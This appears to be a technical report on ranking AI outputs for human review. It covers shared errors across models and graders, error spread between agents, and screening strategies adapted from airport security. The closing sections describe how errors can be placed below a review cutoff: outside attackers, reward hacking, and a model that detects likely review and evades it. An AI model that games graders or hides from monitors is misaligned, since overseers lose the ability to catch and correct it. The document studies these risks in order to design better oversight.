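Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, compared several ways to rank verdicts on AI responses for human review. In their data, people had compared pairs of responses on four criteria, such as task performance and communication style, and had chosen an overall winner or declared a tie. Pan and colleagues produced 26,710 verdicts with a fixed rule that averaged the four criteria. The rule stood in for an AI grader but used people's own scores, so the test leaves out any mistakes an AI would make in reading the responses.

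The rule picked the opposite winner from the person in 487 cases. It also named a winner in 1,548 cases where the person had declared a tie, so the total is 2,035 errors if missed ties count. The table shows recall for three of the rankings under both definitions of an error. The classifier was trained separately for each definition, using 18,674 earlier verdicts.

| Order of inspection | Opposite winner: 1% effort | 8.3% | 20% | Missed ties included: 1% effort | 8.3% | 20% |
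|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest lead first | 3% | 27% | 64% | 3% | 23% | 56% |
| Conflicting criteria first, then smallest lead | 6% | 54% | 74% | 3% | 24% | 51% |
| Trained classifier | 13% | 54% | 76% | 4% | 32% | 61% |

At 20% effort, checking verdicts with conflicting criteria first finds more opposite winners than checking those with the smallest leads first, but fewer errors overall when missed ties are counted. Whether training a classifier helps also depends on whether missed ties count as errors. At 8.3% effort, the classifier finds about a third more errors than the simple conflicting-criteria rule if they do, but it finds no more opposite winners.

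Missed ties make up three quarters of the errors under the broader definition, so they largely determine which ranking looks best. A developer choosing between two models might care far more about an opposite winner than about a missed tie, and could weight the two errors differently, just as review value takes impact into account. Pan and colleagues measured only how many errors each ranking would put in front of reviewers, not how many the reviewers would correct or how long the work would take.

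## Mistakes that language models share

A suspicion score rates each answer separately, but many errors have a common cause. Language models learn from much of the same text, companies build several products on one model, and an AI agent may copy a false figure from another agent's report. Some shared errors look safe because several models agree on them. Shared errors also make the number of errors that reviewers find vary more from batch to batch. But if the cause is visible, a reviewer who finds one such error can search for the others.

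### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures shared errors using only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counts how often the two chose the same wrong option. The data are multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models) and Helm (71 models).

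On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Replacing a model with a stronger one from another company therefore does not guarantee different mistakes.

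Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. The measure cannot distinguish a tempting option from a misconception that models learned from the same text. In either case, a second model would confirm the first one's error. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

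*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the questions right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions (about 300), but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3% (257).

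The 15 models' average score was 0.746, and the vote did better than 11 of them, so someone who did not know which model was best would have gained by voting. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. But on the roughly 43 questions where the vote rejected an available right answer, the majority would have made a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### Automatic graders with the same blind spots

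Models of different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of automatic grader on responses that people had already graded against a rubric, a list of criteria. One kind is an ordinary language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. The other, a "decision model", returns only a probability for each permitted grade.

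Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 most confident errors of each of two decision models, drawn from seven sets of graded responses, and looked at how three language models had judged the same cases.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because they already allow for general habits, such as grading more harshly than people do. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In the sets with several human raters, those raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

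These repeated errors limit how much a second check can improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With these three language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even when the confidence threshold was set with hindsight. The system mainly saved money. For Jev, the language models repeated its errors most often where its confidence was highest, and those verdicts don't get a second check.

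A formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence a panel of graders provides. If n graders have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

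*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were together more accurate than any one of them, even though they were worth only about 2.6 independent graders. Combinations that used the same model family were largely redundant, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

### Thirty estimates with the same error

Estimates show more precisely how much averaging can remove. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

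error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error it repeats on every attempt at a given question, and u is the variation between attempts. Averaging several attempts reduces only u. Let A be the variance of c across questions and B the average variance of u. The share of the variance due to the question is A / (A + B), which had a median of 0.906 across the models.

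Putting 0.906 into the formula for graders shows that 30 attempts are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. In practice, averaging 30 attempts reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the attempts had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Disagreement became a worse basis for ranking answers when the attempts could influence each other. In teams of five, each copy of the model received the others' answers and revised its own twice. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the variance of the repeated error hardly changed. A ranking should therefore use the disagreement measured before the copies exchange answers.

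Using different models helped a little. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models, but it did no better than the team that used only its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested models of 3 to 72 billion parameters with extended reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models.

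### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

The same split explains why a score built on disagreement misses a shared error. Suppose several graders score an answer whose true quality is t. They all make the same error c, and grader j also makes an individual error u_j:

score_j = t + c + u_j.

The average score is t + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting it from grader j's score leaves u_j − ū, which does not contain the shared error c. The differences between graders' scores are therefore the same whether c is zero or very large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a more general version of this result and concludes that graders' scores cannot identify a common error without an outside check or further assumptions. This limitation matters even more when a model learns to produce outputs that the graders score highly.

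The number of errors that escape review varies widely in practice. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer the same questions independently. The table uses Liu's and Kohli's figures to estimate what would happen if reviewers inspected every item on which the models disagreed and no others.

| Panel | Effort | Recall | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
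| Liu: four models, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 15% | 91% | 0.5% |
| Liu: four models, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 52% | 74% | 30% |
| Kohli: nine models, relations between sentences | 68% | 90% | 9% |

On the mathematics questions, disagreement is an excellent suspicion score because wrong answers tend to differ while right ones coincide. On the general-knowledge questions, reviewers who relied on it would inspect half of the answers and still miss a quarter of the errors. But the panel's majority answer was right on only 46% of those questions, far below the scores usually reported for such models, so the way Liu asked or graded the questions may account for some of the shared errors.

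Liu traced unanimous errors on a set of graduate-level science questions to conventions that every model applied. For example, the models gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. Reviewers who can check only a fixed number of answers, and who start with those on which the models disagree, would reach such an error only after checking all the disagreements.

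Other companies' models can make the same errors that one model repeats with confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports an exploratory comparison in which smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A second provider's model would catch some of the first model's confident errors and repeat others.

Disagreement between models is a better sign of error when the mistakes they share cancel out. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines language models that simulate people's answers, and attributes 58% of the variance in their errors to mistakes the models share. Disagreement identified invalid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87 when the models estimated differences, 0.16 higher than when they estimated absolute levels. This is probably because subtracting one estimate from another removes any error that is the same in both.

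Giving models different information may also help. *The record is part of the task* (2026) compares classifiers for maintenance, safety and recall reports, including one that read a full narrative and one that read a synopsis. These two made partly different errors. Ranking their disagreements first caught more of the synopsis model's errors at every review budget from 1% to 30%.

A classifier trained to find errors can still share a language model's mistake if its training labels contain that mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which many labels are wrong in the same way, because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learns the faulty convention and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. A probe could fail similarly if another language model that makes the same mistake had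 graded its training answers.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 30 errors, as in the example that introduced the curve, and each error has a 60% chance of falling above the cutoff. Reviewers then find 18 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the variance is 30 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.2 and the standard deviation is about 2.7, so in most batches reviewers find between 15 and 21 errors.

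Now suppose 20 of the 30 errors share a cause and get nearly the same suspicion score, so the reviewers catch either all of them or none. The average number caught is still 18, but the 20 linked errors contribute 20² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 96 to the variance, and the other ten contribute 2.4. The standard deviation is √98.4, about 9.9.

| | All 30 independent | 20 caught or missed together |
|---|---|---|
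| Average number found | 18 | 18 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Typical result | 15 to 21 | about 26, or about 6 |
| Chance of finding 10 or fewer | 0.3% | 40% |

An effort-to-recall curve averaged over many batches shows 60% recall in both cases. With the linked errors, however, hardly any batch comes close to 60%, because recall is about 87% when the group falls above the cutoff and about 20% when it falls below. A manager who relied on the average would expect to miss 12 errors per batch but would miss about 24 in two batches out of five.

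The formula for graders applies here too. The average correlation between two of the 30 errors is the share of pairs within the linked group, 380/870 or about 0.44, so the 30 errors provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A test on one such batch is very weak evidence of future recall, and anyone who calculates a margin of error should resample whole groups of related errors instead of single outputs.

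A common cause can also make errors occur together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer the same sets of questions up to 100 times to see whether their answers to certain questions tended to be right or wrong in the same runs. With independent sampling, Ali found no such tendency within a single model, although the test could have missed small clusters. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed, the number that determines the sampler's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. A company that uses one prompt for thousands of outputs could therefore make their errors occur together, even if the underlying model does not.

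Ali also compared 24 models with each other. Apart from some models being better overall, the largest pattern came from preferences for particular answer letters. The small model Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies. In an ensemble, this habit could look like missing knowledge, but anyone who noticed it would know where to look for more errors.

### Searching for the rest

Errors that share a cause make review easier when the cause is visible. If 20 of 1,000 outputs contain the same mistake, a random check of 50 includes one of them on average and has roughly a 65% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who recognises the cause and can search for it may then find the rest without working through the ranking. Fact-checkers have a similar opportunity when a few sources post many of the fakes.

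The Colombian law questions show that some causes of shared mistakes are easier to trace than others. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a 2014 resolution whose text the models had not received. Someone who discovered this on one question could search for every other question that referred to a missing document. Another of the ten depended on contested legal doctrine, which is harder to trace because nothing similar in the text marks it.

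Patterns in the models' errors can help reviewers decide what to check even when all the models agree. In Kohli's experiment, false reports of a contradiction made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine models got wrong, though only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. Reviewers could therefore start with unanimous verdicts of "contradiction", which a ranking by disagreement would put last.

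Some evaluators already group errors before people examine them. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, had people label 22 failed tasks instead of every failed attempt, because repeated attempts often produced related or identical code. On one task, five failed attempts produced the same code. On another, all five were different, but the task received one label, "incomplete fix". Grouping by task reduces the amount of reading but may put different mistakes under one label.

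Language models can do the grouping too. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives a model a list of error types and asks it to merge those with similar meanings into broader categories. But errors with similar descriptions can have different causes. A wrong total, for example, may come from a misread table in one report and from faulty arithmetic in another.

These procedures organise failures that someone has already detected. No one appears to have measured whether grouping a queue helps people find more errors in the same time. A fair test would give two teams the same outputs and the same hours, but group only one team's queue by likely cause. That team might inspect one or two outputs from each group, then search further in the groups where it found errors. This would lower precision at the start if one group contained most of the errors, but it would reduce the risk of using all the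 hours on a single cause.

### Errors that spread between agents

In a multi-agent system, several language models divide up a task and use each other's work. One agent might collect figures, a second analyse them and a third write the report. A wrong figure from the first agent can then cause errors in both the analysis and the report, even if the other two agents do their own parts correctly.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of six systems, every agent eventually adopted it, including some systems where one agent's job was to review the others' work. Agents do not always make errors worse, though. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a measure that is above 1 when false content grows along a chain of agents and below 1 when later agents reduce it.

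How each agent responds to errors in its inputs can help predict where errors will spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these responses and combined them into a model of the whole system. The model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed spread, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. Reviewers could use such a model to see which agents pass errors on and which correct them.

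Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to place a limited number of checks in such a system. Their method represents messages and intermediate results as points in a network, with arrows from each output to the outputs that use it. Each output gets a weight:

weight = rounds since its agent's last check × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

The weight does not depend on how suspicious the output looks. BRA-Audit then adds up, for every output, the weights of the unchecked material that feeds into it. It places the first check where a check would reduce this total most, recalculates, and places the next one.

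For example, a chain might have five messages, each based on the one before, from agents that have all gone one round since their last check. The weights, in order, are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A check on one message covers everything up to that point and protects all the messages after it, so its value is the total weight up to that point multiplied by the number of later messages.

| Message checked | Weight covered | Later messages protected | Value of the check |
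|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The second message is the best one to check first, although the first message has the highest weight. Once that check is in place, checking the first message adds only 5 instead of 20. An ordinary ranking gives each item a fixed score, so it would not account for this. Checking the last message has no value by this measure, so BRA-Audit has a separate rule that always checks the final result.

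In the tests, a fifth of the agents had instructions to spread false information. This lowered accuracy on a set of logical reasoning questions from 92% to 39%. Checking 40% of the candidate points raised accuracy to 86% with BRA-Audit and 82% with random placement, a difference of only six of the 150 questions. BRA-Audit had a clearer advantage on research tasks, where it scored 0.902 out of 1 and random placement scored 0.821.

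More checking also caused more false alarms. On reasoning runs without planted errors, BRA-Audit wrongly flagged 4.7% of cases when it checked 40% of the points and 12% when it checked all of them. A false alarm wastes more than the inspection itself, because the system then discards the affected work and repeats it.

The auditors in these tests were language models, so the results do not show how well human reviewers would do if the checks were placed the same way. A person would need much longer to read everything since the previous check, so the number of checks would be a poor measure of effort. The planted falsehoods may also have been easier for the auditors to recognise than a misconception they shared with the agents. If an auditor approves an output containing a shared misconception, BRA-Audit treats that output as trusted for the rest of the round, and later checks do not go back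 past it.

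## Errors placed where reviewers do not look

Someone who wants a false claim to escape notice can adapt it to the reviewers' method, and training can push a language model's outputs in the same direction without anyone intending it. Unlike ordinary mistakes, these targeted errors are wrong or harmful outputs shaped to receive a low suspicion score. Airport and border security faces the same problem, and researchers in that field have worked out when to inspect in order of suspicion and when to inspect at random.

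### Inspecting in order of risk

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, consider a search for a single dangerous item, such as one container of illegal cargo on a ship. Each item i has a known probability pᵢ of being the dangerous one, and these probabilities add up to 1. If inspectors can list the items and inspections are always accurate, they find the dangerous item soonest, on average, by inspecting items from most to least probable.

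To see why, suppose an item with a probability of 0.02 comes just before one with 0.05. Swapping them moves the more likely item up one place and the less likely one down one place, which lowers the expected number of inspections by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Similar swaps keep lowering it until the list is in descending order of probability. That order also gives the best chance of success for any fixed number of inspections.

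If inspectors sometimes overlook the dangerous item, they may have to go back to items they have already cleared. Let pᵢ be the initial probability that item i is the dangerous one, and s the chance of recognising it during an inspection. After m unsuccessful inspections of item i, the chance that another one succeeds is proportional to pᵢ(1 − s)ᵐs. If reviewers overlook one error in five, s is 0.8. An item with a probability of 0.30 that has passed one inspection then scores 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048, while an unopened item with a probability of 0.05 scores 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.040. Rechecking the first item is therefore the better use of time, provided that the second look is independent of the first. A reviewer who missed an error because of a misconception will probably miss it again, so someone else should take the second look.

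### The square-root rule

Checkpoint officers cannot work down a list because they see travellers in whatever order they arrive. If they keep no record of whom they have cleared, they may search the same person on every trip. Press asked how often such officers should pick each person for a search in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009).

Let qᵢ be the chance that any given search falls on person i. On average, it takes 1/qᵢ searches to reach that person. Since person i is the one the officers want with probability pᵢ, the expected number of searches is

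Σ pᵢ/qᵢ.

The chances qᵢ must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one person to another cannot reduce the expected number of searches, so the rate of change pᵢ/qᵢ² must be the same for everyone. This makes qᵢ proportional to √pᵢ, and the expected number of searches becomes (Σ√pᵢ)². A person who is 100 times as likely to be the target should therefore be searched only ten times as often.

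Suppose there are 101 people. One has a 50% chance of being the target, and each of the others has a 0.5% chance.

| How officers choose | Searches that fall on the main suspect | Expected number of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 1% | 101 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 101 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | 60.5 |
| Down a list, each person once | only the first | 26.3 |

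Searching in proportion to risk does no better than ignoring risk, because half of all searches go to a suspect whom the officers may have cleared many times. The square-root rule reduces this waste, and a list with a record of past checks eliminates it. When officers may fail to recognise the target, Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the chance of a search should be proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so people whose guilt is harder to detect are searched more often. They also note that travellers who pass the checkpoint more often should face a lower chance of a search on each trip.

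Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport has to stop an attacker before the flight rather than on a later trip. The aim should therefore be to minimise the chance that the attacker gets through. For a single checkpoint, this chance is Σ(1 − qᵢ)pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that person i is the attacker and qᵢ is the probability that person i is searched. Officers with time for M searches minimise it by searching the M people most likely to be the attacker.

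Meng's example has 880 passengers and 220 searches. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the attacker, 200 have a 0.25% chance, and 640 have about a 0.016% chance. The table gives Meng's results for one checkpoint and extends the calculation to an attacker who passes several.

| How officers choose 220 people | Escapes 1 checkpoint | Escapes 5 | Escapes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same top 220 every time | 15% | 15% | 15% |
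| Square root of risk | 34% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Everyone equally often | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |

Ranking is by far the best method when there is one checkpoint. With 20 checkpoints it is by far the worst, because the officers never search anyone below the cutoff at any of them. Meng proves that as the number of checkpoints grows, the best fixed chances of being searched approach equal chances for everyone, even if the risk estimates are perfect.

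An AI answer that goes straight to a customer is like the passenger at a single checkpoint, because reviewers have one chance to stop it. They get repeated chances to stop an account that posts every day or an AI agent that works for weeks. Companies that review AI outputs have little use for the square-root rule itself, because they can list the outputs and record which ones they have checked. But a company that applies the same ranking every day and never looks at the sources that rank low has the 15% problem.

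### An adversary who knows the cutoff

All these results assume that the risks are fixed. If someone knows the cutoff and can keep a harmful item below it, a fixed ranking will never bring that item to a reviewer. Recall on such errors is zero even if recall on ordinary errors is 60%, and a curve drawn from past errors would not show the difference.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, modelled the American system that rated passengers as high or low risk. Everyone went through basic screening. High-risk passengers, and a share r of the others chosen by lot, also had a thorough search. If C is the chance that the system rates an attacker as high-risk, the chance of a thorough search is

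C + (1 − C)r.

If an attacker knows that the system has rated them low-risk, C is zero and only the random share r remains. C may be modest even for attackers who don't know their rating. The system in use on 11 September 2001 flagged six of the 19 hijackers, and Martonosi and Barnett took 50% as a plausible guess for later versions.

A thorough search also has to find something that basic screening would miss. With p₁ and p₂ as the chances that basic screening and the thorough search detect the weapon, the chance of stopping an attack is

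Q = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁)(C + (1 − C)r).

If p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 50% and C is 50%, which are rough guesses, and there are no random searches, Q is 35%. Raising C by 5 percentage points adds only 1.5 points to Q. Because every passenger goes through basic screening, improving it by 5 points adds the full 5 to Q, if the thorough search improves equally. For AI outputs, the equivalent of basic screening is an automatic check on every output. Improving that check would also help with outputs that rank too low for human review.

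Screening can also deter attacks by making them look unlikely to succeed. Martonosi and Barnett give an example where basic screening works 20% of the time, the thorough search works 85% of the time, and the system rates 60% of attackers as high-risk. An attacker who does not know their own rating has a 41% chance of success. Suppose attackers give up if their chance is below 25%. One who learns of a high rating gives up, since the chance is only 15%, while one who learns of a low rating goes ahead with an 80% chance. Now only 40% × 80% = 32% of would-be attackers succeed, so the system is safer when attackers know their ratings. But attackers willing to accept a 15% chance would go ahead with either rating, and the figure would remain 41%.

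### Randomising the order

Random checks can be more likely to pick some items than others. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied privacy officers who look for hospital staff opening patients' records without good reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts of various types. If officers check the most serious type first, staff who know this can choose a violation of another type.

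Yan and colleagues therefore treat auditing as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other responds after seeing it. The auditor chooses how often to use each order for reviewing the alert types and limits the time spent on each type. Each potential violator then compares the gain from an undetected violation with the penalty for a detected one, and may decide not to commit the violation.

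A small example shows why the probabilities matter. Suppose there are two types of alert, and officers have time to inspect all the alerts of one type each day. An undetected violation is worth 3 to the violator if it is type A and 1 if it is type B. Penalties and costs are zero.

| Officers' policy | Gain from A | Gain from B | Violator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 1 | B, for a gain of 1 |
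| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | A, for a gain of 1.5 |
| Inspect A on 75% of days | 0.75 | 0.75 | either, for a gain of 0.75 |

The fair coin is worse than the predictable policy because it leaves the more serious violation unchecked half the time. The best mixture makes both violations equally unattractive. With many alert types, finding the best policy is very hard. Even with a single fixed order, setting the caps is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, so Yan and colleagues use approximations. On six weeks of hospital logs and on 1,000 credit applications, these approximations did better than methods that ignored violators' responses. The alerts were real, but the violators' behaviour came from the model.

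Police and air marshals have used policies of this kind. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes one program that chose where Los Angeles airport police placed road checkpoints and dog patrols, and another that assigned marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in many such games, a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can plan as if the attacker is, because the best policy against an attacker who watches is also a good one against an attacker who does not. This guarantee can fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once. That exception matters here because a publisher may post many stories, and a language model may write thousands of outputs, before anyone reviews them.

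The policy can be public, but the result of each draw has to stay secret until the attacker has acted. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that if an attacker could see which places the defender was monitoring that day, the defender's average result would be a weighted average of the results of fixed policies, so randomizing could not beat the best fixed policy. Reviewers of AI outputs can keep the draw secret by sampling after the outputs are final. But if an agent's actions take effect immediately, a later check can only discover the damage.

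### What random checks protect, and what they cost

Suppose reviewers can inspect B of N items and choose a share e of those inspections by lot. They first inspect the top (1 − e)B items in the ranking, which leaves N − (1 − e)B. From these they draw eB at random, so any item below the ranked part has a chance of

eB / (N − (1 − e)B)

of being inspected. With 1,000 items, 200 inspections and a random share of 20%, reviewers take the top 160 and draw 40 of the other 840. A targeted error among those 840 has a 4.8% chance of inspection, compared with zero under a fixed ranking.

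The drawback is that reviewers no longer check the 40 items ranked from 161 to 200, which are more likely to be wrong than a random 40. If the top 160 contain a share R′ of the ordinary errors, and c is the chance from the formula, total recall is R′ + c(1 − R′). The table is based on the assumed curve R = b^0.317, where R is recall and b is effort. This curve gives 60% recall at 20% effort, as in the original example of 1,000 outputs.

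| Share of the 200 checks drawn by lot | Chance of inspecting a targeted error | Recall on ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 59% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 58% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 54% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

On this curve, a random share of 20% lowers recall by 2 points. The loss is small because the curve is fairly flat near the cutoff. If the 18 errors in the top 200 were spread evenly, the same share would cut recall to about 50%. Reviewers can estimate the loss from their own curve before they choose a share. They may have another reason to accept it, since random checks also help them estimate how many errors they missed.

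With a 4.8% chance of including any given lower-ranked output, the random sample would miss a single disastrous one about 95% of the time. It is more likely to catch repeated errors. If 20 targeted errors are spread among the 840 lower-ranked outputs, there is about a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one. If someone plants one error in each batch, the chance that reviewers have opened at least one passes 50% after 15 batches. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise an error when they see it.

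Deterrence requires a heavy penalty. Someone with a 4.8% chance of being caught comes out ahead on average unless the penalty is more than about 20 times the gain, because 95.2% divided by 4.8% is about 20. A hospital employee who could lose a career for looking at a neighbour's records may well be deterred, but an anonymous publisher with nothing to lose would not be.

### Publishers of false stories

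Reis and colleagues tested the fakeness score on 2018 WhatsApp images, whose publishers had no reason to avoid a high score. If the score were widely used, publishers who knew what raised it could change their behaviour, and its advantage over ranking by shares might shrink.

Some scores are harder for publishers to evade than others. A publisher who wants to influence an election needs people to see the story, so it cannot stay low in a ranking by shares without losing reach. It probably has less need for many copies on the web, although the number of copies was the strongest predictor in the Brazilian study. A score that relies on something publishers cannot give up could therefore work better in practice than one with slightly higher recall in a test. Such a score still gives incomplete protection, because a rumour that only a few hundred people see can lead to violence.

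Random checks are unlikely to catch a false claim that appears only once, because fact-checkers face too many claims, but they can catch one that is widely repeated. Suppose 20,000 claims remain after Full Fact's software has filtered the day's text, and staff can read 200 of them, 160 chosen by rank and 40 at random. A claim outside the top 160 then has a 0.2% chance of being read. If the same false claim appears 500 times among the 20,000, however, the random sample has about a 64% chance of including it at least once. Sampling individual appearances, before software merges the repeats, therefore favours widely repeated falsehoods without using a score that publishers could learn to avoid.

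When software ranks claims for human review, a publisher can influence whether a person looks at one. If the software also judges claims from what it finds on the web, as RealTiCheck does, the publisher could also change the verdict by getting false material into the search results. Limiting the search to mainstream news improved RealTiCheck's accuracy and should also make it harder to mislead. It is unclear how much harder, because the improvement was measured on existing datasets, whose claims and evidence were not written to deceive this system.

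The risk is greatest if nobody reads the claims that the software clears. In the earlier example, the software cleared 600 of 1,000 claims, 72 of them wrongly. Those were ordinary mistakes, and a publisher who could get false claims cleared at will could exceed that rate. If people reviewed 30 of the 600 cleared claims at random, each would have a 5% chance of being checked.

### Three causes of targeted errors in AI outputs

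Outside attackers most closely resemble the adversaries in the security models. They may want a language model to produce something harmful without reviewers catching it. How well they can evade review depends on what they know about the suspicion score, so a company has good reason not to reveal the scores of individual outputs. Penalties such as closing an account may deter some attackers, but only if opening another account is difficult.

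Training can also produce targeted errors without an attacker. If a developer trains a model to earn low suspicion scores, the model may improve its answers, or it may learn to make the kinds of mistakes that the score does not detect, which researchers call reward hacking. Choosing the least suspect of several answers has a similar effect, even if the model does not change. Either way, the remaining errors disproportionately have low suspicion scores, so an effort-to-recall curve drawn before the training or selection will be too optimistic.

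A third possibility is that the model itself acts to avoid detection. Unlike the effect of selecting answers, this could involve the model responding to signs that a review is likely. Frontier models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Random checks still help if the model cannot tell which outputs people will inspect.

Deterrence is hard to apply to such a model, because nobody knows what would work as a penalty or how much risk would deter it. Discovery is more valuable, though, since copies of a model share the same weights and one confirmed case is a reason to examine the others. Suppose 20 of the 840 outputs ranked too low for review are of this kind, and reviewers recognise half of those they open. A random check of 40 of the 840 then has about a 38% chance of exposing at least one. If reviewers cannot recognise such outputs, the chance is zero however many they check.

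### Selecting answers by their scores

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how far selection can exploit automatic graders. Suppose a developer generates K answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score from several graders. Each average score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The winning answer may be the best, or it may have won because its error was large and positive.

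Let v be the variance of the error in the average score, and assume that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For any positive number λ, the expected value of the largest of K errors is at most

(log K)/λ + λv/2.

This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where the limit is √(2v log K), using natural logarithms. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true quality by at most this much on average, apart from any constant error shared by all K answers. The winner's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice this limit.

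With several equally accurate graders, v is one grader's error variance divided by the number of independent graders the panel is equivalent to. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. The table uses Kohli's correlation of 0.391 and shows the limit on overstatement in units of one grader's standard deviation. Kohli's models chose between categories instead of giving numerical scores, so the numbers are only illustrative.

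| Graders | Best of 2 answers | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.18 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Nine, correlation 0.391 | 0.80 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Any number, correlation 0.391 | 0.74 | 1.65 | 2.32 |
| Nine, independent | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.24 |

Nine correlated graders lower the limit by about a third, and adding more hardly lowers it further. The limit rises slowly but indefinitely with the number of answers.

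An experiment with school mathematics questions found a similar pattern. A small model wrote 32 answers to each question, and five graders scored them. Averaging the five scores instead of using a single grader reduced overstatement and raised the share of questions where the highest-scoring answer was right by about 3 percentage points. Even so, that answer was right on only 10% of the 120 test questions, although at least one of the 32 answers was right on about 37%. Other ways of combining the scores did not clearly pick more right answers than the plain average. Only about 3% of the model's answers were right, so the effects may differ in size for stronger models.

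The mathematical limit also applies to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the graders' errors still meet the same assumptions. It does not cover training in which the model and the graders keep changing in response to each other, which could make the errors larger. A developer can train against one score and reserve another for ranking outputs for human review. But if the two scores share errors, training against the first will also teach the model to exploit those errors in the second.

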